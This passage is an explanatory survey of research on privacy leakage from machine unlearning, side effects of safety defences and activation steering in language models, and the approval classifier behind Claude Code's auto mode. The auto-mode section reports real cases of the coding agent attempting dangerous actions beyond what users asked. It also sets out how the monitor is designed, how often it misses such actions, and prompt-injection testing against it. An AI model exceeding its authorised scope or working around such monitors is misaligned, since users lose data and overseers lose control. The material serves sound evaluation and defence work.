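4. The observer queries the new model and guesses $b$.

The system is $\rho$-insecure if some observer guesses correctly with probability at least $\rho$. A coin flip is correct with probability 1/2. The definition requires hiding which record was deleted, but not that a deletion took place. Gao and colleagues compare this to a document with blacked-out passages.

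In the game for deletion reconstruction, the observer sees no candidates and has to produce a guess $e$ for the deleted record $e_i$. An attack is $(\rho,\varepsilon)$-successful if

$$\Pr[\mathrm{dis}(e,e_i)\le\varepsilon]\ge\rho$$

where $\mathrm{dis}$ measures how different two records are. The salary calculation always gives the exact answer, so it has $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$.

Reconstruction is harder than inference, and an observer who can do it can usually win the inference game too. Suppose two random records are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then an observer with a $(\rho,\varepsilon)$-successful reconstruction can guess correctly in the inference game with probability at least $\rho-\delta$, because when the records are that far apart, a reconstruction within $\varepsilon$ of the deleted record can't also be within $\varepsilon$ of the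 other one. If 95% of pairs of employees have different salaries, an observer who uses the salary calculation wins at least 95% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also played the games with real data, retraining fully after each deletion. Using simple comparisons of the models' outputs, they identified the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regression on Boston house prices, every time for decision trees, and only 54.2% of the time for a small neural network trained on wine data. Several of these datasets had only a few hundred records, so each record had more influence than it would in a large model.

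In a test with a classifier of handwritten symbols, researchers recovered recognisable versions of 40 out of 100 deleted images. The classifier labelled 35 of the 40 reconstructions correctly. When the researchers tried the same approach without a deletion, only one image got the correct label.

### Harm to people whose data stays

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for their data to be deleted. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. For each unlearning method, they made 40 unlearned versions of every classifier, each with 200 images from one category removed. They measured how confidently an observer could tell, before and after unlearning, that a retained image was in the training data.

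The worst results came from NegGrad+, which trains the model to do worse on the deleted images while continuing to train it on the rest. For nearly 70% of the retained images, the observer did better after unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the extra training on retained images, which can make the model fit them too closely. The observer judged each model separately, so this harm doesn't depend on comparing versions.

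The 70% figure counts examples and doesn't measure how much worse off each one was. The observer was also unusually powerful, because it knew the training procedure and could train many similar models. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings but argue that privacy tests should assume a strong attacker.

In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026), Fu, Naderloui and colleagues reported that retained data becomes easier to recognise even after exact retraining. They used six datasets and five unlearning methods. With an existing test that examines one model at a time, the share of retained records recognised as training data rose from 80.3% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.3% to 83.4% on TinyImageNet, another image collection. A second table gives 92.9% and 86.4% for what appears to be the same setting. Fu and colleagues' own method, which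 uses both versions of the model, recognised 96.1% and 94.6%.

These percentages don't count false alarms, so a test that called every record training data would score 100%. A more informative test has the method sort records into deleted, retained and never used, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. After retraining, the method scored 92.5% overall on TinyImageNet but 59.3% on CINIC-10.

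The results also depend heavily on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. When neither version was very overfitted, the method scored only 37.5% on CIFAR-10, not much better than guessing. Some of the increase in exposure may therefore come from how the second model happened to train rather than from the deletion. Chen and colleagues had found a smaller effect on retained records when they deleted a single record, with an AUC below 0.6 for every model they tried.

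### Language models

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing versions of a model helps someone recover deleted text. They fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on three collections used to study unlearning. They then started again from the original models and fine-tuned them without 10% of the collection. This is exact deletion for the fine-tuning data, and it takes far less computation than repeating a language model's whole training. The observer knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to recover the rest word for word.

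| Model and collection | Recovered with new version only | With old version only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Phi-1.5, WMDP | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama2-7B, WMDP | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion protected the text very well from someone who had only the new model. Someone who had kept the original model could already recover some of the text, and could recover more by using both models. The increase was large for Phi-1.5 but only about a seventh for Llama2-7B on MUSE. Wu and colleagues found that the increase shrank as they trained the original model for longer, because it had then memorised more of the text.

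WMDP is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so those rows are relevant to unlearning for safety. If a developer releases a new version of a model with dangerous material removed, the release could help someone who still has the old version find that material.

Approximate methods can leave traces in the new version too. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on a set that included invented private details and false answers, then used an approximate method to remove them. A strong observer was still at least 80% accurate at telling these examples from ones the model had never seen. *Forget What Comes Next* (Pawelczyk, 2026) presents a newer method that weakens the statistical link between the text to be forgotten and the model's internal representations of it. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it was the only one in the comparison that made one type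 of planted training example undetectable while keeping the model almost as useful.

However, comparing a model's answers before and after deletion can still reveal which records were deleted even when the deletion is more thorough, and may work better. In Fu and colleagues' TinyImageNet tests, the score for identifying deleted records was 91% after full retraining and 78% after gradient ascent, an approximate method. They suggest that approximate methods leave some of the deleted records' influence, so the model's answers about those records change less.

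### Whether an observer has both versions

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, objects that this kind of access is sometimes impractical, especially for models that outsiders can only query. Chourasia and Shah leave such comparisons out of their analysis because the comparisons rely on information published before the deletion request, which they think the right to be forgotten doesn't cover. That may settle what a company owes the person, but the comparison still exposes the person's data.

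The assumption is realistic for models with downloadable weights. Wu and colleagues point out that users often save earlier copies for fine-tuning, and a developer can't recall them. For a model behind an API, the observer must have saved outputs about the deleted record before the deletion, so they must already have been interested in it. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) catalogues published attacks on unlearning, and nearly all of those on language models require the weights.

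Chourasia and Shah also show that the later version alone can reveal deleted data if people's deletion requests depend on what the earlier version revealed. Suppose a database contains either $\{-2,-1,2\}$ or $\{-2,1,2\}$, and its owner publishes the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first database sums to −1, so only 2 remains, while the second sums to 1, so only −2 remains. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the new sum, can tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

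In a more realistic version, a model exposes one member of a small group. Many others in the group then request deletion, and the group's absence from the next model hints at who that member was. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records also requires protecting the records that remain.

### Reducing the leak

Developers can weaken the attack by processing several deletions together. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, deleting 0.2% of the records at once instead of a single record lowered the AUC of Chen and colleagues' attack from 0.972 to 0.842. The legal deadline of about a month leaves some time to group requests. Grouping may help less with language models, since Wu and colleagues found that the amount of deleted text made little difference.

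Chen and colleagues found that SISA made deleted records harder to identify than full retraining did, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite on all three image datasets in their main comparison.

Another option is to release less information with each answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the observer only the predicted label, without probabilities, the AUC for one attack fell from 0.969 to 0.546. Giving the probability of just the top answer barely helped, lowering the AUC to 0.948. They warn that an observer may still estimate the missing probabilities by sending many queries.

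Fu and colleagues compared this with two changes to training. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training, which reduces overfitting. Differential privacy adds noise that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Gao and colleagues prove that a strong enough version of it prevents the attacks they define. The table gives the observer's overall score at sorting records into the three groups and the model's accuracy on its own task.

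| Defence | Observer's score, CIFAR-10 | Model's accuracy | Observer's score, small language model | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 46.3% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Differential privacy | 34.6% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 31.2% |

With differential privacy, the observer could do little better than guess, but the image classifier lost 18 percentage points of accuracy. Fu and colleagues prefer dropout as a compromise, although it has no comparable guarantee. Qian and colleagues tested 21 attacks and defences and found that existing defences are generally not robust, and that the protection some of them give varies with the number of samples the attacker uses.

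Fu and colleagues applied differential privacy to both the original and the updated model. Developers who add it only after the first deletion request can't protect the version people have already seen, so they have to accept the loss of accuracy from the first release.

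## Defences that raise other risks in language models

Unlearning can expose the data it removes, and other defences can raise risks that have little to do with their purpose. For example, editing a language model to reduce its bias can also make it more likely to comply with harmful instructions. Researchers use the term "non-target risk" for a risk that a defence was not meant to reduce. They noticed this problem in image classifiers before measuring it in language models.

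### Robust image classifiers and privacy

Someone can change the pixels of a photo so slightly that people don't notice, and still make a classifier mislabel it. The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that confuses the model most, then trains the model to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

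Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's prediction is.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether training a classifier to resist adversarial examples makes it easier to tell if a given image was in the training data. Guessing would be right half the time. On the CIFAR-10 images, an observer was right 57.4% of the time with an ordinary classifier and up to 75.7% of the time with an adversarially trained one. The advantage over guessing, defined as $2(A-0.5)$ for accuracy $A$, rose from 14.9% to 51.3%. In the worst case, on a set of face photos, training for resistance made the advantage 4.5 times as large.

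This may be because the formula trains the model to be stable only around its training images. One CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 96% of manipulated training images but only 47% of manipulated new ones, so stability around an image was a clue that the image came from the training data. Ordinary overfitting probably contributed too. Accuracy on unmodified new images fell from 95% to 87%, while accuracy on training images stayed close to 100%.

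In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed published results on seven defences and eight risks and found many more such side effects. For instance, differential privacy tends to widen the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. They conjecture that the common causes are overfitting and memorisation, where memorisation is how much a model's answer about one record depends on having trained on that record.

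They predict side effects by looking for a factor that links the defence to the risk. For example, adversarial training increases the difference between how a model treats training records and other records. Membership inference exploits that difference, so they predict that adversarial training increases the risk of membership inference. Their predictions agreed with most of the published results, but an expert has to decide which factor matters most when several conflict. In their paper on *AMULET*, a software library for such tests, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) note that nobody has yet evaluated all these factors comprehensively.

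### Nine risk scores before and after a defence

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, took the question to language models with a method called CrossRiskEval. They describe a model $M$ by a list of risk scores,

$$\mathbf{R}(M)=(r_1,r_2,\ldots,r_9)$$

and measure all nine again after applying a defence. A developer would normally check only whether the target risk went down. Meng and colleagues looked at the scores in the other two categories.

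| Category | Risk | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Average toxicity of the model's responses |
| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful instructions it doesn't refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless questions it refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Error rate at telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotypical statements it agrees with |
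| Fairness | Bias query | Share of biased questions it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Disagreement with people's judgments about privacy |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of direct requests for private information it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Share of real email addresses it reproduces correctly |

Software did all the scoring. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, so an evasive or useless answer could count as a failure to refuse. The leakage test used a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, and its prompts included real names and addresses as examples, so a model might sometimes guess an address from the pattern of the others without having memorised it.

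Meng and colleagues studied four families of defences: alignment training (such as RLHF), unlearning, differential privacy, and model editing, which changes the internal components that seem to produce a problem. They left out filters and other software separate from the model, so their results don't apply to guardrails.

The researchers built 18 defended models by applying six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to three base models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, where B stands for billions of parameters). They kept only versions that reduced the target risk about as much as the original studies had reported. No version lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the side effects. The researchers also tested 14 defended models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, published by the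 defences' own developers.

Each model went through every test five times. If $\bar p_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{post}}$ are the average scores before and after the defence, the relative change is

$$\text{RCR}=\frac{\bar p_{\text{post}}-\bar p_{\text{pre}}}{\max(\bar p_{\text{pre}},\,0.001)}\times 100\%$$

The 0.001 avoids dividing by zero. The researchers paired each of the five runs of the defended model with a base model run that used the same prompts and random seed, then applied a paired t-test. When $p<0.05$, they called a rise in a non-target risk a conflict and a fall a synergy. Otherwise, they called the result inconclusive.

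### Which defences raised which risks

The researchers compared six non-target scores for each of 32 models, making 192 comparisons. They excluded 26 in which the score started at 0.05 or lower and moved by less than 0.05. Of the remaining 166, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change. Half of the 166 (83) were conflicts, in which a non-target risk rose, and about a quarter (45) were synergies, in which it fell. Only three of the 32 models had no conflicts.

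Most of the excess of conflicts (where a defence raised another risk) over synergies (where it lowered one) came from other developers' models, which had 41 conflicts and 8 synergies. The researchers' own 18 models had nearly equal totals, 42 and 37, but the balance depended heavily on what the defence was for. Fairness defences produced 22 conflicts and 8 synergies, and privacy defences produced 11 and 12. Safety defences lowered other risks about twice as often as they raised them, with 9 conflicts and 17 synergies. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that making a model safer usually makes it less fair or less private.

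Fairness defences raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, but privacy defences raised a fairness risk in only 5 of 15 and lowered one in 6. The same defence could also have opposite effects on different models. One score measured how far a model's judgments about privacy diverged from people's. DPO, an alignment method, raised this score by 28% on the smallest Llama model but lowered it by 9% and 3% on the other two models.

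A significant t-test result here shows only that two particular models behave differently on a particular set of prompts, not that training the defence again would have the same side effect. This is because the five runs differ only in the random sampling of the model's text, and there is only one trained version of each defended model. Many of the published models scored almost identically across the five runs, so even a very small difference would count as significant.

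Meng and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests. Even if no defence had side effects, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives on average. That is far too few to explain the 128 significant results, but a weak result for a single model could easily be chance. The tests also aren't independent, since each model contributes up to six comparisons, and four of the published models started from the same base.

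### When a risk doubles from almost nothing

Some non-target risks more than doubled, but a relative change can be misleading without the scores behind it.

| Model and defence | Non-target risk | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning | Privacy leakage | 0.338 | 0.541 | +60% |
| Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning | Bias agreement | 0.191 | 0.488 | +156% |
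| Llama 2 13B, DAMA | Misuse | 0.400 | 0.649 | +62% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Safe Unlearning | Privacy query | 0.024 | 0.312 | over +1,200% |
| Gemma 2 2B, DPO | Bias query | 0.002 | 0.004 | +100% |

The change in the third row matters much more than the one in the last row, even though the percentages alone make the last row look worse. In the third row, the model went from complying with 40% of harmful instructions to 65%. The scores in the last row are consistent with a test of 95 questions repeated five times, in which the model answered one biased question before the defence and two after it. The researchers left this comparison, among others, out of their totals.

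DAMA, a fairness method, edits the parts of a model that seem to spread stereotypes. In the same 13B model, it also reduced the correlation $\rho$ between the model's judgments and people's judgments about what should stay private from 0.5 to almost zero. The privacy agreement score, $(1-\rho)/2$, therefore rose from 0.250 to 0.496, where a higher score means less agreement.

Safe Unlearning, a safety defence, brought Mistral's judgments about privacy closer to people's, lowering its disagreement score from 0.458 to 0.334. But it also made the model reproduce many more email addresses.

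### Direct questions can miss a problem

Mistral refused every direct request for private information both before and after Safe Unlearning, so a developer who ran only this test would have seen no change. The extra leakage appeared only with prompts designed to extract email addresses. Similarly, after Safe Unlearning the model still refused every biased question but agreed with far more stereotypes.

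A direct question mostly tests whether the model recognises a request it should refuse. The model may still contain the information it refuses to give, and a defence can change how easily other prompts extract it without changing that refusal. Meng and colleagues argue that shallow tests can therefore create a false sense of trustworthiness.

The second example is weaker because the rise in leakage is smaller than the typical variation between runs. With Safe Unlearning on the smallest Llama model, the score for direct privacy requests fell from 0.050 to 0.034, while leakage rose from 0.200 to 0.226. Leakage scores for this model had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs.

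Weak tests had already hidden side effects in image classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Song and colleagues' simpler test looked only at the classifier's confidence on unmodified images, and adversarial training raised the observer's accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.3%. When the test also used manipulated images, the observer's accuracy reached 64.5%. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that earlier work may have severely underestimated how much models reveal about their training data. Under better tests, existing privacy defences were less effective than their developers had reported.

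### Whether the defence itself was to blame

The side effects might come from the extra training a defence involves, whatever that training is for. Meng and colleagues tested this in four cases where a non-target risk had risen. They trained the same base models on school mathematics problems, with matching learning rates, numbers of steps and batch sizes.

In two cases, mathematics training lowered the risk, although the defence had raised it by 35% and 20%. In the other two, it raised the risk by less than the defence did, by 10% compared with 36%, and by 20% compared with 56%. (The 10% may be too low, because the published scores imply a rise of roughly 18%.)

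These controls make it unlikely that the amount of training explains the whole effect in those four cases, though training in general may account for part of the rise in two of them. Other harmless training might still have had the same effect. Mathematics problems contain little about privacy or crime, whereas training on everyday conversations might have changed how the model responds to such topics.

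The researchers then looked inside the models for a cause. They studied individual neurons, units in the network that each compute a number, called an activation, from the text. The analysis had three steps:

1. For each risk, they chose a word that signals it, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request. They estimated which neurons had the most influence on the probability of that word.
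2. They took the neurons that appeared on the lists for both the target risk and the non-target risk, then raised and lowered each one's activation. Some neurons pushed the two risks in opposite directions. There were 30 to 185 of these in each case.
3. In the defended model, they reset those neurons to the activations they had in the base model and checked whether the non-target risk went back down.

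In one case, a fairness defence had raised the probability of the signal word from 0.142 to 0.552. Resetting 52 neurons brought it down to 0.427, which reversed

$$\frac{0.552-0.427}{0.552-0.142}\approx 30\%$$

of the increase. Across the five cases where a non-target risk had risen, the reset reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Resetting similar neurons with no apparent connection to the risk made almost no difference.

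This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the neurons and observed the result. But they had selected these neurons for their influence on the signal word, so resetting them was likely to have some effect on it. The probability of one word is also only a rough guide to what the model would write. In two of the five cases, about 70% or more of the increase remained after the reset. Meng and colleagues present the neurons as one possible pathway and don't claim they are the main cause.

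### Freezing the neurons involved

The researchers used the same analysis to develop a repair, which they call Conflict-Aware Freezing. They repeated the defence's training but froze the weights going into and out of the identified neurons. The other weights that the defence normally trains could still change, and training continued until the defence met its original target.

| Model and defence | Non-target risk | Base model | Original defence | With freezing | Share of rise offset |
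|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

An offset of 196% means that freezing lowered the score by almost twice as much as the defence had raised it, leaving it lower than before the defence. The 100% offset is a small improvement because the original rise was only 0.009. The misuse result is more useful in absolute terms, since the defended model complied with about 8 fewer harmful instructions in every 100. Freezing reduced general knowledge only slightly, with MMLU scores at most 0.7 percentage points below those of the base models.

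Developers need to know which other risk went up before they can use this repair, because they first have to find the neurons for that risk. Meng and colleagues report the effect only on that risk and on MMLU, so freezing the neurons could have raised a third risk that they didn't measure. They also don't compare the repair with freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. That comparison would show how much the choice of neurons matters, since restricting training in any way might reduce side effects somewhat.

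### Steering a model without retraining it

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. Activation steering adds a vector $v$ to the model's activations $h$, so that $h'=h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Developers usually compute the vector by comparing the model's activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, February 2026) reported that steering three open models for harmless purposes, such as reducing needless refusals or producing answers in a standard data format, also made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering against needless refusals raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The paper recommends running safety tests both with and without steering.

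Steering for safety can have side effects too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that steering models to make fewer things up could shift their political leanings, to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning ability hardly changed. Applying the steering only to prompts that seemed relevant often reduced the side effects but didn't remove them. One possible explanation is that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so moving along one disturbs others, but Siu and colleagues stress that they have not tested this.

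They report side effects as absolute changes because a relative measure can make a trivial change in an extreme score look large. In absolute terms, the doubling of Gemma's bias score would have been a change of 0.2 percentage points.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used stricter statistics than Meng and colleagues. They measured 67 behaviours in three models, based their significance tests on variation across 96 prompts, and corrected for the number of tests. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested still showed a significant side effect. Steering in random directions barely changed the scores, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the effects. This range isn't directly comparable with the 77.1% for defences, because most of the behaviours, such as being thorough or concise, aren't risks.

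Ong and colleagues also found that steering towards one behaviour often changed a second, while steering towards the second had no effect on the first or the opposite effect. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers therefore can't rely on the common shortcut of checking how similar two steering vectors are. Similarity is the same in both directions, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A method that estimates how a steering vector's influence spreads through the model did better. Without any steering, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects. Developers could use such forecasts to decide what to test first.

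### Larger models

All the language models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and none was a frontier system. Siu and colleagues compared three sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At every size, weakening refusals had the largest side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering the user. This is some reason to expect patterns to carry over between similar models, but it is little evidence about much larger ones.

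Meng and colleagues mostly studied the effect of adding a single defence to a finished model, whereas frontier developers can train for safety, fairness and privacy together and correct side effects before release. This could make the problem smaller, but it would help less if developers tested mainly with direct questions, because Mistral passed those while leaking more addresses.

The same defence raised a risk in one small model and lowered it in another, so the published results are not enough to predict whether a defence would raise or lower other risks in a particular frontier model. The model's developer would have to measure those risks with and without the defence.

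## An approval classifier that lets a coding agent run longer

A safety layer can leave a model unchanged and still affect how much work people give it. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow actions that a person previously had to approve. The classifier blocks many dangerous commands that people would have let through, and makes it practical to leave the agent running for hours.

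### What the classifier replaced

According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, Claude Code originally required approval before every file edit and shell command (a text instruction to the computer). This was cautious, but it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

The frequent requests also wore people out. At launch, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did look more critically at some requests.

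Many users had already turned off some of the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, auto mode skips review for reading files, editing most files in the project folder, and anything the user has already allowed with a narrow rule. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and work the agent hands to other agents. Anthropic exempted project edits because checking them would slow routine coding and programmers can inspect and undo them with version control.

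The classifier is a language model. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

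When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although automated scripts and organisations using the product's health-privacy configuration still started with manual approval.

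### What people and the classifier caught

For the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The company also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through, so a few different examples could have changed the rate considerably.

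Adding the second stage made the classifier block fewer harmless actions but miss more dangerous ones. The quick first-stage check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

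Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Each tester saw one planted command, so the study recorded 1,053 decisions, but these did not cover 1,053 different commands or come from real customer sessions.

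The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With the classifier already in place, the testers' review would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

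This is strong evidence that the classifier beats inattentive review of obviously dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that the classifier didn't block everything, but that figure is for an earlier version.

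Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how much harm Claude had caused and checked whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. It found serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

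These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and kinds of work.

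Anthropic also hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added. The independent developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026) welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation.

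### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse figure. When the researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests in April, auto mode allowed 81% of the dangerous actions the agent attempted.

The researchers deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job for a certain support ticket, on a system with similarly named jobs that the agent should leave alone. The user's goal is clear, but the agent has to work out which job the user means. The researchers counted an action as dangerous if it affected anything outside what the user had authorised.

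While carrying out the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were dangerous by this definition. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

The classifier never reviewed 51 of those 115 actions because they were file edits inside the project folder. Such edits are usually easy to undo, but the project folders in this test contained files representing the state of running systems, so an edit could count as deleting somebody else's data. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did review, or 70%.

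That is still about four times the 17% that Anthropic reported, and the choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's cases arose by accident in ordinary work, whereas this test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable. Deleting old stored files, one of the four task types, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that type, the overall miss rate would have been 64%.

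The classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed, a far higher rate than in Anthropic's test. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with all permission checks off, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

No people reviewed the same actions, so the test doesn't show whether manual approval would have been better. A person would also have needed to look up who owned each job, and the study of paid testers suggests that few people would do that after dozens of prompts. But a user who knows which job they meant has information that the classifier lacks.

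A later study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a moderate benefit from auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which an ordinary-looking request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The researchers replaced both Claude and Anthropic's classifier model with models from other companies, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product people use. The run without approval also used different software around the agent, which may explain some of the gap.

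The same experiment suggests a better design. When the researchers kept Claude Code but replaced its classifier with a checker that ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and then judged the results, harm fell to 10.0%.

### Longer runs and more code

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for others to review and merge). Neither figure comes with an explanation of how Anthropic calculated it.

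Auto mode plausibly caused much of the ninefold increase, because it removes most of the prompts that used to interrupt the agent. But the classifier may not be the only reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This separate change could make ambiguous requests riskier, since the agent has to guess more often what the user meant.

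The 25% is much weaker evidence of an effect. People who adopted auto mode early might have submitted more pull requests than their colleagues even without it, perhaps because they already used Claude Code more heavily or had work that suited it better. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would help, but their output might have risen anyway as the models improved. Randomly assigning some users to each mode would give a clearer answer.

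More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work. A developer could split the same work into smaller pieces, or colleagues could use the time saved on approvals to review the extra code.

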